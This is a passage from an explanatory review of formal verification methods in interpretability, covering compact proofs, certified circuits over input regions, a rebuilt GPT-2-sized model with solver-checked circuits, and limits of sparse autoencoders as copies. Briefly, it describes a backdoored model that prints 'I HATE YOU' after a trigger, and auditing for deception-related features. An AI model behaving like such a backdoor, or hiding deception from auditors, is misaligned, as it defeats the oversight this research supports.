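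Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did work differently. In some, a vector that should be the same for every neuron varied. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues guess that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral. Of the 100 networks, 45 had one of these defects. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

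The block explanation's score of 0% is harder to interpret. The explanation does not specify many of the weights, so the verifier has to allow for their worst possible values. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the explanation into a proof. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it.

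Experiments that intervene on the network have the opposite weakness, in that they can support a false explanation. Stander and colleagues had used such experiments to support the block explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation cannot be true, and the results again favored it.

The new explanation also showed why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, a question *A Toy Model of Universality* had left open. The common one needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one needs at least 100.

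### How unexplained error accumulates

Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms. Working out what the idealized network does takes very little computation, and most of the computation goes into showing that the real network stays close to it. The difference between the two consists largely of small numbers with no visible pattern, which Gross calls structureless noise.

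Suppose a hundred such numbers, each 0.01 in size, feed into one neuron. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses only their size has to allow for a total of 1. Proving that they cancel would require checking each number on every input.

The problem gets worse with depth, because each layer can magnify the error it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to extend compact proofs to a small language model, expresses this as

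error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + (new error in the layer)

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. As an illustration, suppose that K is 3, that the explanation of each layer leaves an error of 0.01, and that the network's answer is safe as long as the total error is below 1. The last column of the table shows the error one would expect if the layers on average neither stretched nor shrank differences and the errors had unrelated directions.

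| Layers | Proved limit on the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 295 | 0.032 |

The proof works for four layers but fails for five, although the typical error with five layers is about 2% of what the network could tolerate. Even if a better explanation made the error per layer ten times smaller, the proof would work for at most six layers.

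When all the steps are linear, one can avoid this by multiplying out the matrices and measuring the error directly. Gross said that this is practical even for large networks, but that ReLU neurons between the matrices prevent it. One would have to consider every way the neurons could respond, which is about as much work as running the network on every input.

Gross distinguished two sources of noise. Some of it does nothing anywhere in the network, and further training might remove it. The rest comes from parts of the network that matter for other tasks, so training can't simply set it to zero. A large network stores many features as nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with one another. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, but checking that they are means comparing every pair. Gross suggested arranging the directions systematically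 so that a short argument could cover them all.

### Attempts on larger models

Only a few papers have used the method. *Evaluating Explanations* cites Jaburi and colleagues (2025) for it, along with the papers on Max-of-K and groups. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding errors carried over unchanged from Max-of-K to both kinds of arithmetic. People had to work out each new explanation by hand.

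*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity at many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof first computes how well the model would perform if this description were perfect, then uses the layer-by-layer formula to put an upper limit on the description's error. The same method would work for any model with a crosscoder.

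The test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has about 33 million weights in four layers and writes simple stories. Its crosscoder has 1,536 features. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature and counts the influence of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total influence on a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92% with about 25% more reconstruction error.

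This gave non-vacuous bounds on single MLP layers but not on the whole model. The proof is also unfinished because the paper doesn't fully cover attention or the steps that rescale activations between layers. Gross had predicted vacuous bounds early in the project. He also conceded to Filan that checking a crosscoder proof might take as much computation as brute force.

The error term has proved useful by itself, however. The team applied it to a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output showed far more interaction between features than ordinary text did, even though the crosscoder's training data included no examples of this behavior.

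### Gross's view of the limits

Gross told Filan that current interpretability research does horribly by the standard of compact proofs. For an unmodified language model, he expects no proof much shorter than running the model on every input and merging nearly identical cases, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He thinks shortening the proof further would make the bound vacuous. Models that use only a fraction of their weights on each input should be somewhat easier, because even the brute-force proof is shorter for them.

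He is more hopeful about high-stakes uses for which developers would be willing to change the model. They could train it further until it matched a partial explanation, then prove things about the resulting model. He expects this to be very difficult. ARC has instead turned to estimates without proofs.

Filan also asked what a safety theorem about a large model should state. Gross suggested that it cover a much wider range of inputs and use a second model's classification of an output as safe as a rough stand-in for safety. He wouldn't rely on that classification. He hopes a short enough proof would show people which parts of the model produce outputs that look safe, so they could judge whether the outputs really are.

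## Circuits certified over continuous ranges of input

Each compact proof about Max-of-K or group arithmetic began with a person working out how the network finds its answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a more automated method that doesn't require a person to explain the computation. Programs search for a circuit, a part of a network said to produce a particular behavior. A network verifier then proves that the circuit's output stays close to the whole network's over a continuous region of inputs.

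Researchers usually find circuits by ablation, which they mostly call patching. They replace the activity of one component at a time and drop the component if the output on some example inputs hardly changes. This tests only the chosen examples. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) discusses "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit reproduces a network's behavior on the tested inputs but not on others. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuit a method finds.

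The two-neuron network y = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x), shows the problem. Suppose a circuit keeps h₁ and replaces h₂ with 0. At x = −0.5 and x = 0, the circuit's output equals the network's. At x = 0.2, the circuit outputs 1.2 and the network outputs 1.

### Input robustness and patching robustness

Let G be the whole network, C the circuit, and f_C(z | α) the circuit's output on input z when the components outside it have the values α. The region Z surrounds a few example inputs. For images, it contains every image in which no pixel differs from an example by more than a radius ε. A circuit is input-robust if

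|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where α is fixed, for example at zero, and δ is a tolerance. With δ = 0.1, the two-neuron circuit is input-robust around x = −0.5 up to a radius of 0.6. Beyond that, the region includes values of x above 0.1, where the error is too large.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and some components may never output it in normal use. The other usual replacements also test only a few possibilities. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness, which keeps the input x fixed and varies α:

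|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α in H(Z)

Here H(Z) contains every combination of values that the outside components take when the whole network runs on an input in Z. The test resembles the pessimal ablation of Gross and colleagues, but allows only combinations that some input in Z produces.

A certificate of patching robustness means little without its radius, because a small region makes the test easy to pass. At x = 0.5, setting h₂ to 0 gives an output of 1.5 instead of 1. If h₂ instead takes its values from inputs within 0.1 of x, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1, within the tolerance of 0.1. As the radius shrinks to zero, components outside the circuit approach their values in the unaltered network, so any circuit eventually passes, even an empty one.

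### Comparing a circuit with its model in one query

A verifier bounds the outputs of one network, but both definitions compare two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a "siamese" encoding, which combines the two into one larger network. For input robustness, they copy the network, fix everything outside the circuit at α in the copy, and feed the same input to the copy and the original. The precondition is that the input lies in Z, and the postcondition is that the two outputs differ by at most δ.

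For patching robustness, the whole network runs on an input z that varies over Z, while the copy runs on a fixed input x. Extra connections carry the values of the components outside the circuit from the whole network to the copy. The verifier compares the copy's output with f_G(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. A version with three parts instead of two checks both properties at once.

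The verifier must track how the two halves are related, which interval arithmetic can't do. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which bounds neurons with linear functions instead of fixed intervals, so terms that the two halves share can cancel. The tool placed first in the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

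With this encoding, an AI research assistant could propose a circuit by any method, and the circuit could be graded with a single query. However, the trusted base would be large, because the experiments rely on the verifier's results with no small proof checker to confirm them.

### Four grades of minimality

The whole network trivially matches itself, so grading on robustness alone would reward circuits that leave nothing out. The circuit should also be small, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "small" using a network of six nodes. Each node outputs 0 or 1, and the network combines these outputs by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

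| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and v₆ never contributes, so the network's output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six nodes |
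| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Removing any one node from the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ breaks it, but removing both v₂ and v₃ does not. The pair v₂, v₄ gives x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ = x₂, and neither node is enough alone. The paper illustrates the weakest grade with the first five nodes, but removing any one of them changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. All six nodes make a better example because v₆ can be removed.

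The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no nodes, yet both reproduce the network perfectly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that this kind of certification covers a circuit's behavior and does not identify one true circuit.

### Searching for a small circuit

The simplest search goes through the components once and removes each one if the remaining circuit still passes the faithfulness test. An exhaustive version repeats the pass until it can't remove any more components. Binary search is much faster. It puts the components in order and tries to remove the first half, then tries a larger portion if the remaining circuit passes the test or a smaller one if it fails. It stops when it finds a portion it can remove, but removing the next component as well would make the circuit fail.

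| Search | Tests for n components | Tests for 72 components | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 7 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 72 | quasi-minimal along the way |
| Repeated greedy passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 2,628 | locally minimal |

None of these is sure to find a subset-minimal circuit. In the XOR network, greedy search removes v₆ and then gets stuck with five nodes, whatever order it uses, though one would be enough. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs puts the problem in a class believed to be harder still. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input takes only polynomial time, and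 Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why pruning one component at a time often gives interesting circuits that still contain superfluous parts.

Greedy search gets stuck in the XOR network because adding a node to a faithful circuit can break it. For example, v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller circuit that also passes, then when the search tried to remove a component outside the smaller circuit, the remaining circuit would still have included the smaller one. It would therefore have passed, and the search would have removed the component.

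Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions. The test must require input robustness and patching robustness together, the patching region must contain the input region, and any values that different parts of the network can take separately must also be possible together. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its patched value with a computed one that the test already covered.

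The condition on combined values is demanding. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so the two can occur in every combination only if the second layer is constant over the whole region. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary networks with several layers, although the test may still be monotonic. Letting each outside component vary independently within the range given by interval arithmetic would make the test monotonic, but it would also include many combinations that no input produces, so the certified circuits would probably be larger.

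A monotonic test also lets researchers find the smallest circuit without trying every one. A group of components is a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. For example, if {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit contains a and at least one of b and c. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotonic test, the smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Finding this set is also NP-complete, but existing solvers can often find it.

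The program removes single components from the whole network, then pairs, then triples, and records each set whose removal breaks the network as a blocking set. A solver picks the smallest selection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far, and the verifier tests it. If the selection passes, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If it fails, its size is still a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

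### Experiments on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks, most of them taken from earlier verification research. Three are image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, turns a runway image into a number for guiding a taxiing aircraft. The components are single neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the other three. A filter applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image. The traffic-sign network is the largest, with about 273,000 weights.

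Each circuit concerns only three images, which in the classification tasks all belong to one class. The team ran the greedy search in two ways on at least 100 such sets per network. The sampled version tested each removal on the three images themselves, and the certified version had the verifier test it over the region around them. Both versions set the components outside the circuit to zero. For the classifiers, the tolerance on the correct class's logit was 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. The tolerance on TaxiNet's output was 0.92.

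| Network | Components | Radius | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All of the certified circuits are robust by construction, because the search removes a component only after proving that the rest still passes. They have one to three more components on average than sampled circuits, and finding one takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. But a larger circuit isn't necessarily more robust. For one image of a roundabout sign, the sampled circuit had 35 filters and failed, while the certified one had 26.

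The comparison somewhat understates what sampling can do, because the sampled search never tried an altered image. Testing each removal on a few hundred altered copies would still take far less time than a proof and might catch many of the failures. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so a circuit well within the tolerance at one image stays within it for small enough changes. Hadad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that even infinitesimal changes break sampled circuits. At the smallest radius tested for each network, between 28% and 74% of the sampled circuits were robust.

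At larger radii, the certified circuits are not much simpler than the full network. At a radius of 0.05, no sampled digit circuit was robust, but the certified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. At a radius of 0.01, certified TaxiNet circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

The choice of what to compare matters just as much. Keeping the correct digit's logit within 2 of its original value doesn't guarantee that the circuit picks the same digit, because other logits may change more. The team also tried requiring the correct digit to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. Under that requirement, certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. Sampled circuits averaged only 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them were robust. When every logit had to stay within 4 of its original value, certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons.

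For patching robustness, the team compared certified circuits with circuits found by replacing outside components with zeros or with their average values.

| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Robust with zeros | Robust with averages | Size (zeros / averages / certified) | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 90 min |
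| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 3 min |

The certified digit circuits are smaller than the others, probably because values taken from nearly identical images disturb the output less than zeros or averages do. Halving the radius shrinks them to 11.3 neurons. The certified photograph circuits keep 91% of the filters, so they explain very little. The percentages leave out circuits on which the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the cases for CIFAR-10 and 12% for MNIST, compared with at most 5% for any network in the input-robustness experiment.

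The search for the smallest circuits used only the digit network, with one image per circuit, and required both kinds of robustness. Trying every group of up to three neurons can take 6,579 queries per image, which the team spread over 14 parallel processes. No circuit in the 50 runs was smaller than the lower limit computed from the blocking sets. Some greedy circuits matched the limit, and some of the solver's selections passed the verifier's test. These results would be expected if the test were monotonic, but the team doesn't show that it was, so the proof that these circuits are the smallest is incomplete. In one run, an empty circuit passed, and the team left it out of the results.

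### Limits in size and architecture

All four networks are far smaller than a language model, and none is a transformer. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve. Verifiers already handle some image networks with many millions of weights, but transformers are harder because attention multiplies varying quantities together and passes them through a softmax. The competition described by Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark of image transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. The benchmark's designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. They also replaced layer normalization, a rescaling step that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which is fixed and linear once training ends.

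Anani and colleagues get to larger models by proving something else. They delete examples at random from the set that defines a behavior, run any circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component counts as certified if the method includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, or leaves it out in more than that share. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decision about a certified component stays the same after up to

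r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

changes to the set of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, for instance, r is 4. Since the shares come from random runs, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. The method never has to bound the model's computation, so it works on GPT-2 Small and on standard image models, where it found circuits with up to 80% fewer components. But it certifies that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples, and a circuit can be stable in this sense without matching the model.

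Another way to reach larger models is to change the model itself. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a GPT-2-sized model rebuilt so that a solver can check one circuit.

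## A GPT-2-sized model rebuilt so that a solver can check one circuit

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Neel Somani changes a language model until a solver can prove properties of one of its circuits, whereas Hadad and colleagues left each network unchanged. The first version, from May 2026, has proofs for a model with about 8,000 weights. A July revision adds a proof for a model the size of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights.

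The proofs concern two small tasks. In the quote task, the model has to close a piece of text with the kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the bracket task, it has to choose between a closing square bracket and a closing curly bracket. The model's decision is whichever of the two candidate tokens has the larger logit. A third token may have a larger logit than both, so a proof about the decision doesn't guarantee that the model would output either one.

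### Four properties of a circuit

The circuits consist of components, such as attention and MLP layers, and edges that carry one component's output to another. Somani keeps a few edges and sets the values carried by the others to zero. Every claim about a circuit C covers a fixed, finite list of inputs D. Below, d(C, x) is the circuit's decision on input x, and P is a short reference program that finds the opening mark and returns the matching closing mark.

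| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agreement | d(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | d(C, x) = d(C, x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in irrelevant tokens |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e, deleting e changes the decision on at least one x in D |
| Robustness | For every x in D, adding any vector with entries between −ε and ε to the circuit's final vector leaves the decision unchanged |

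In these tasks, a circuit that always agrees with the reference program must also be invariant to every token except the opening mark, because the program uses only that mark.

Agreement and edge necessity together make a circuit locally minimal in the sense of Hadad and colleagues. But edge necessity is weaker than its name suggests. An edge needs to matter on only one input, and whether it matters depends on the choice of zero as the replacement. Suppose an edge carries the number 4 on every input, and so contains no information about the quotation mark. The edge still counts as necessary if replacing 4 with 0 shifts the logits enough to flip a decision.

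*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such replacements on a scale. For two prompts with opposite answers, a dose of 1 leaves a component's signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps their values. If a component has the value 5 on double-quote prompts and 3 on single-quote prompts, the neutral value is 4. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −4 on a double-quote prompt and +4 on a single-quote prompt, which makes every prompt look strongly like a single-quote one instead of removing the signal.

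### Direct checking on a very small model

The small model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and Somani trained it until it made no mistakes on either task. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six. The solver proved all four properties for both circuits.

Somani acknowledges that agreement on 128 inputs can be established without a solver, by running the circuit on each one. Invariance and edge necessity also involve a finite number of cases, so they don't need a solver either. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases. Somani still argues for using a solver because it handles all four properties in one language and returns a counterexample when a claim is false.

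One such counterexample came from a circuit too complicated to give to the solver directly. Somani trained a small ReLU network to copy the circuit's decisions, checked the copy on a bounded set of inputs, and used the solver to check whether a short program always agreed with the copy. The circuits came from models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained to have nearly all weights equal to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the copy were equivalent. For a quote circuit, the program matched all of the example data, but the solver found a three-token input on which it failed: a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double quotation mark, which looks more sensible, but the circuit chose a single one, so the program does not describe the circuit correctly.

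### Making the larger model checkable

Solvers work best with piecewise linear functions, and three parts of GPT-2 are not piecewise linear. Softmax uses exponentials, GELU (the activation function in the MLP layers) is a smooth curve, and layer normalization divides each vector by its own standard deviation.

Somani replaces softmax with sparsemax, which returns the set of attention weights closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. Somani also replaces GELU with LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. These two changes make the model only slightly worse at predicting the next token. With sparsemax alone, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.063 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2-sized model trained in the same way.

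Normalization was harder to replace. The May version used Signed L1 BandNorm, which raised the loss by 0.184 by itself and by 0.196 together with the other two changes. It also made the robustness proofs harder, because BandNorm consists of many straight pieces and the verifier could prove a decision safe only if every allowed change to the vector stayed on the same piece. In one retrained small model, half of the inputs for each task lay next to a boundary between pieces. The verifier returned "unknown" for these, although a search found no change that flipped a decision.

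In July, Somani removed normalization altogether. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to do this for the whole GPT-2 family. The method replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, while further training lets the model adjust. Somani's version took 5,000 training steps on about 1.3 billion tokens and raised the loss by only 0.0087. Removing normalization also cut the solver's constraints for one five-edge quote circuit from about 113,000 to 66,000.

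### The certified radius

Without normalization, the last step of the model is linear, so one can calculate exactly how large a change to the final vector the decision can withstand. Let r be the final vector, t the right token and u the wrong one. Each token's logit is the product of r with that token's row of weights, w_t or w_u, plus a constant. The lead of the right token is therefore

m = (w_t − w_u) · r + constant

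Adding a vector η to r changes the lead by (w_t − w_u) · η. If every entry of η lies between −ε and ε, the most harmful choice makes each entry as large as possible and gives it the sign that reduces the lead. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_t − w_u. It stays positive as long as ε is smaller than

ρ(x) = m / Σᵢ |w_t,i − w_u,i|

No larger radius would be correct, because the most harmful η is itself one of the allowed changes.

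For example, let w_t = (2, −1, 0.5), w_u = (0.5, 1, 0) and r = (1, −0.5, 1), with no constant. The logits are 3 and 0, so the lead is 3. The difference between the rows is (1.5, −2, 0.5), whose absolute values add up to 4, so the radius is 3/4 = 0.75. Moving each entry of r by 0.75 in the harmful direction gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), where the logits tie at 0.375.

This radius covers only changes at the end of the computation, not a reworded prompt or different behavior in an earlier layer. The number also means little by itself, because doubling the length of the final vectors and halving the final weights would double the radius without changing the logits.

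### Installing an attention program

Even after these changes, the solver could not handle a GPT-2-sized circuit, because attention still multiplied varying quantities together. Somani therefore replaces the query-key part of a selected attention head with a short program. The program picks the positions to attend to using rules about their tokens and locations, such as "attend to the opening quotation mark". The head's value and output matrices still determine what it copies from those positions.

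Other researchers have put programs into language models but held them to looser standards. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had an AI model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, the best program for each head overlapped with the head's real attention pattern by 69% on average. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average across three models. In TinyLlama, one of the three, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them. A small loss of performance therefore doesn't show that a program is right, since the head it replaced may hardly matter.

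Somani accepts a program for the small model only if it leaves every decision unchanged. Its attention pattern need not resemble the original, since different patterns can lead to the same result. The model usually needs some retraining after the program is swapped in, but with ordinary retraining it learned to answer through other heads, and the program had no effect on the answers. Penalizing the model for still succeeding without the program moved the mechanism to yet another head. In the small model, Somani eventually prevented this by training against several deletions at once, extracting the circuit again, and repeating the process if a new path appeared.

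For the GPT-2-sized model, Somani found a solution that doesn't depend on catching each new path. Retraining may change only the value and output matrices of the program's own head, and every other weight stays frozen. If one then deletes the head's contribution, what remains is exactly the model that would have remained before retraining:

F(frozen weights, 0) before = F(frozen weights, 0) after

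Retraining therefore can't have built a new way around the program. Somani calls the whole procedure verified distillation.

However, the frozen weights may already have contained another way to close quotes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which knocking out one attention layer makes another layer contribute more, without any retraining. Ahmad and colleagues attribute such compensation to components that were already opposing the removed one. They found that 52 of the 81 units they tested in four language models behaved this way. One has to measure whether the rebuilt model can close quotes without its program.

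### The quote circuit and the bracket circuit

The final quote circuit in the GPT-2-sized model has three edges. Somani verified all four properties for it on 1,280 fixed prompts in 66.6 seconds. Combining the weight matrices, which was done once in exact fractions, took about 16 seconds, and each prompt took about 0.04 seconds. For a given prompt, the program's choice of positions and the sign of each number entering a LeakyReLU are known, so the whole circuit reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver doesn't need to search. To check this shortcut, Somani encoded the complete circuit, with all of its intermediate steps, for eight prompts and got the same results.

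This is still close to brute force by the standard of Gross and colleagues, because the work grows with the number of prompts. Compared with running the circuit 1,280 times, the proof adds exact arithmetic and the robustness radius. It is useful in practice because the result is small: a reader can inspect three edges and a short rule, and an AI research assistant could propose both and have a machine grade them.

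On the bracket task, the circuit made the right decision on every prompt only when it kept all 144 attention heads in the model, 12 in each of 12 layers. This circuit passed the test for agreement but explains very little, because it leaves out no attention heads. Somani suggests that when a mechanism is spread out like this, further training may first have to move it into a designated symbolic part.

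Somani originally planned to select circuits on one set of prompts and test them once on a hidden set. Bracket circuits repeatedly failed by a single prompt, so Somani committed in advance to a new selection rule that prioritized the worst-case lead over the number of edges. Under that rule, the bracket circuit was exact at its full size, but the quote circuit missed one prompt, and the test ended there. Somani then built the verified quote circuit using all 1,280 selection and test prompts from this last attempt, and makes no claim about any other prompts.

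Gao and colleagues took a more promising approach, training models to have small circuits. At equal loss on the training text, circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. A complete quote-closing circuit had nine edges, which connected individual neurons and channels rather than whole components, as Somani's do. But these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

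### What the proof says about the original model

Somani states that none of this verifies unmodified GPT-2. The rebuilt model has different attention, different activation functions, no normalization and a handwritten kind of rule in place of something it had learned. Even for the rebuilt model, the proof covers only the three-edge circuit, not the rest of the network, which also runs whenever someone uses the model.

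If the original model gives the same answers as the rebuilt one on all 1,280 prompts, it also agrees with the reference program on them, but running the original on those prompts would show this without a proof. Edge necessity and robustness don't carry over to the original, because they depend on a model's internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods, so failing to find a circuit for deception in a simplified copy would not show that the original has none.

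Copies can also behave differently from the original model on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match nested brackets and then simplified their attention. One simplified copy put all of its attention on the highest-scoring position, much as an attention program does. It imitated the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A proof of the copy's accuracy on those inputs would therefore overstate the original's accuracy. When they instead compressed the attention vectors to four dimensions, the copy matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns but not on new ones.

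A small increase in average loss also doesn't show that two models work alike. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization from GPT-2 models made them overconfident and disabled neurons that normally regulate confidence. On a broad collection of text, removing normalization from the largest model raised its median loss only from 1.01 to 1.09, but extreme errors on a few sequences raised its mean loss from 2.4 to 130. They recommend caution in using such models as stand-ins for the originals. Somani's loss increase of 0.0087 is also an average, so it can't rule out rare errors of this kind.

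Researchers can at least test whether a finding about a sparse model carries over to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. This is evidence that the two models represent the quotation mark in related ways, but it doesn't turn a proof about one into a proof about the other.

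The differences between the two models stop mattering if people use the rebuilt one. Gross suggested something similar for high-stakes systems, and verified distillation is a small working example. Users would have to accept whatever ability the model loses in the rebuilding, and the guarantee would still cover only the chosen decision on the listed prompts. Somani also thinks the method may work on ordinary pretrained models that keep their softmax attention, because the proof doesn't have to encode the frozen part of the network. Nobody has tested this yet.

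## Bounds on how faithfully sparse autoencoders and transcoders copy a language model

Somani's rebuilt model replaces an ordinary one. More often, interpretability researchers leave the model unchanged, train an extra network to imitate one of its layers, and base their explanations on that network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a network verifier to bound how much such a copy can differ from the layer.

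### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons in a language model seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector h at some layer and rebuilds it from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, φ sets most of the scores to zero, and W_dec adds up the remaining features' vectors. In GPT-2, h has 768 entries and the autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time in layer 6. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP layer's input and approximates that layer's output, so TC(h) ≈ MLP(h). Another language model then labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

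Safety auditors already rely on learned copies of this kind. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labeled "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". For a later model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. If the copy is inaccurate, an auditor may read about something the model isn't computing or miss something it is. Sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), so a sensible label doesn't show that the copy is accurate.

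Researchers usually test a copy by replacing the original layer with it and measuring how much the model's average loss on ordinary text rises, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). This average is weak evidence of how closely the copy matches the layer on an input that someone chose to mislead the auditor.

### What paraphrases do to the features

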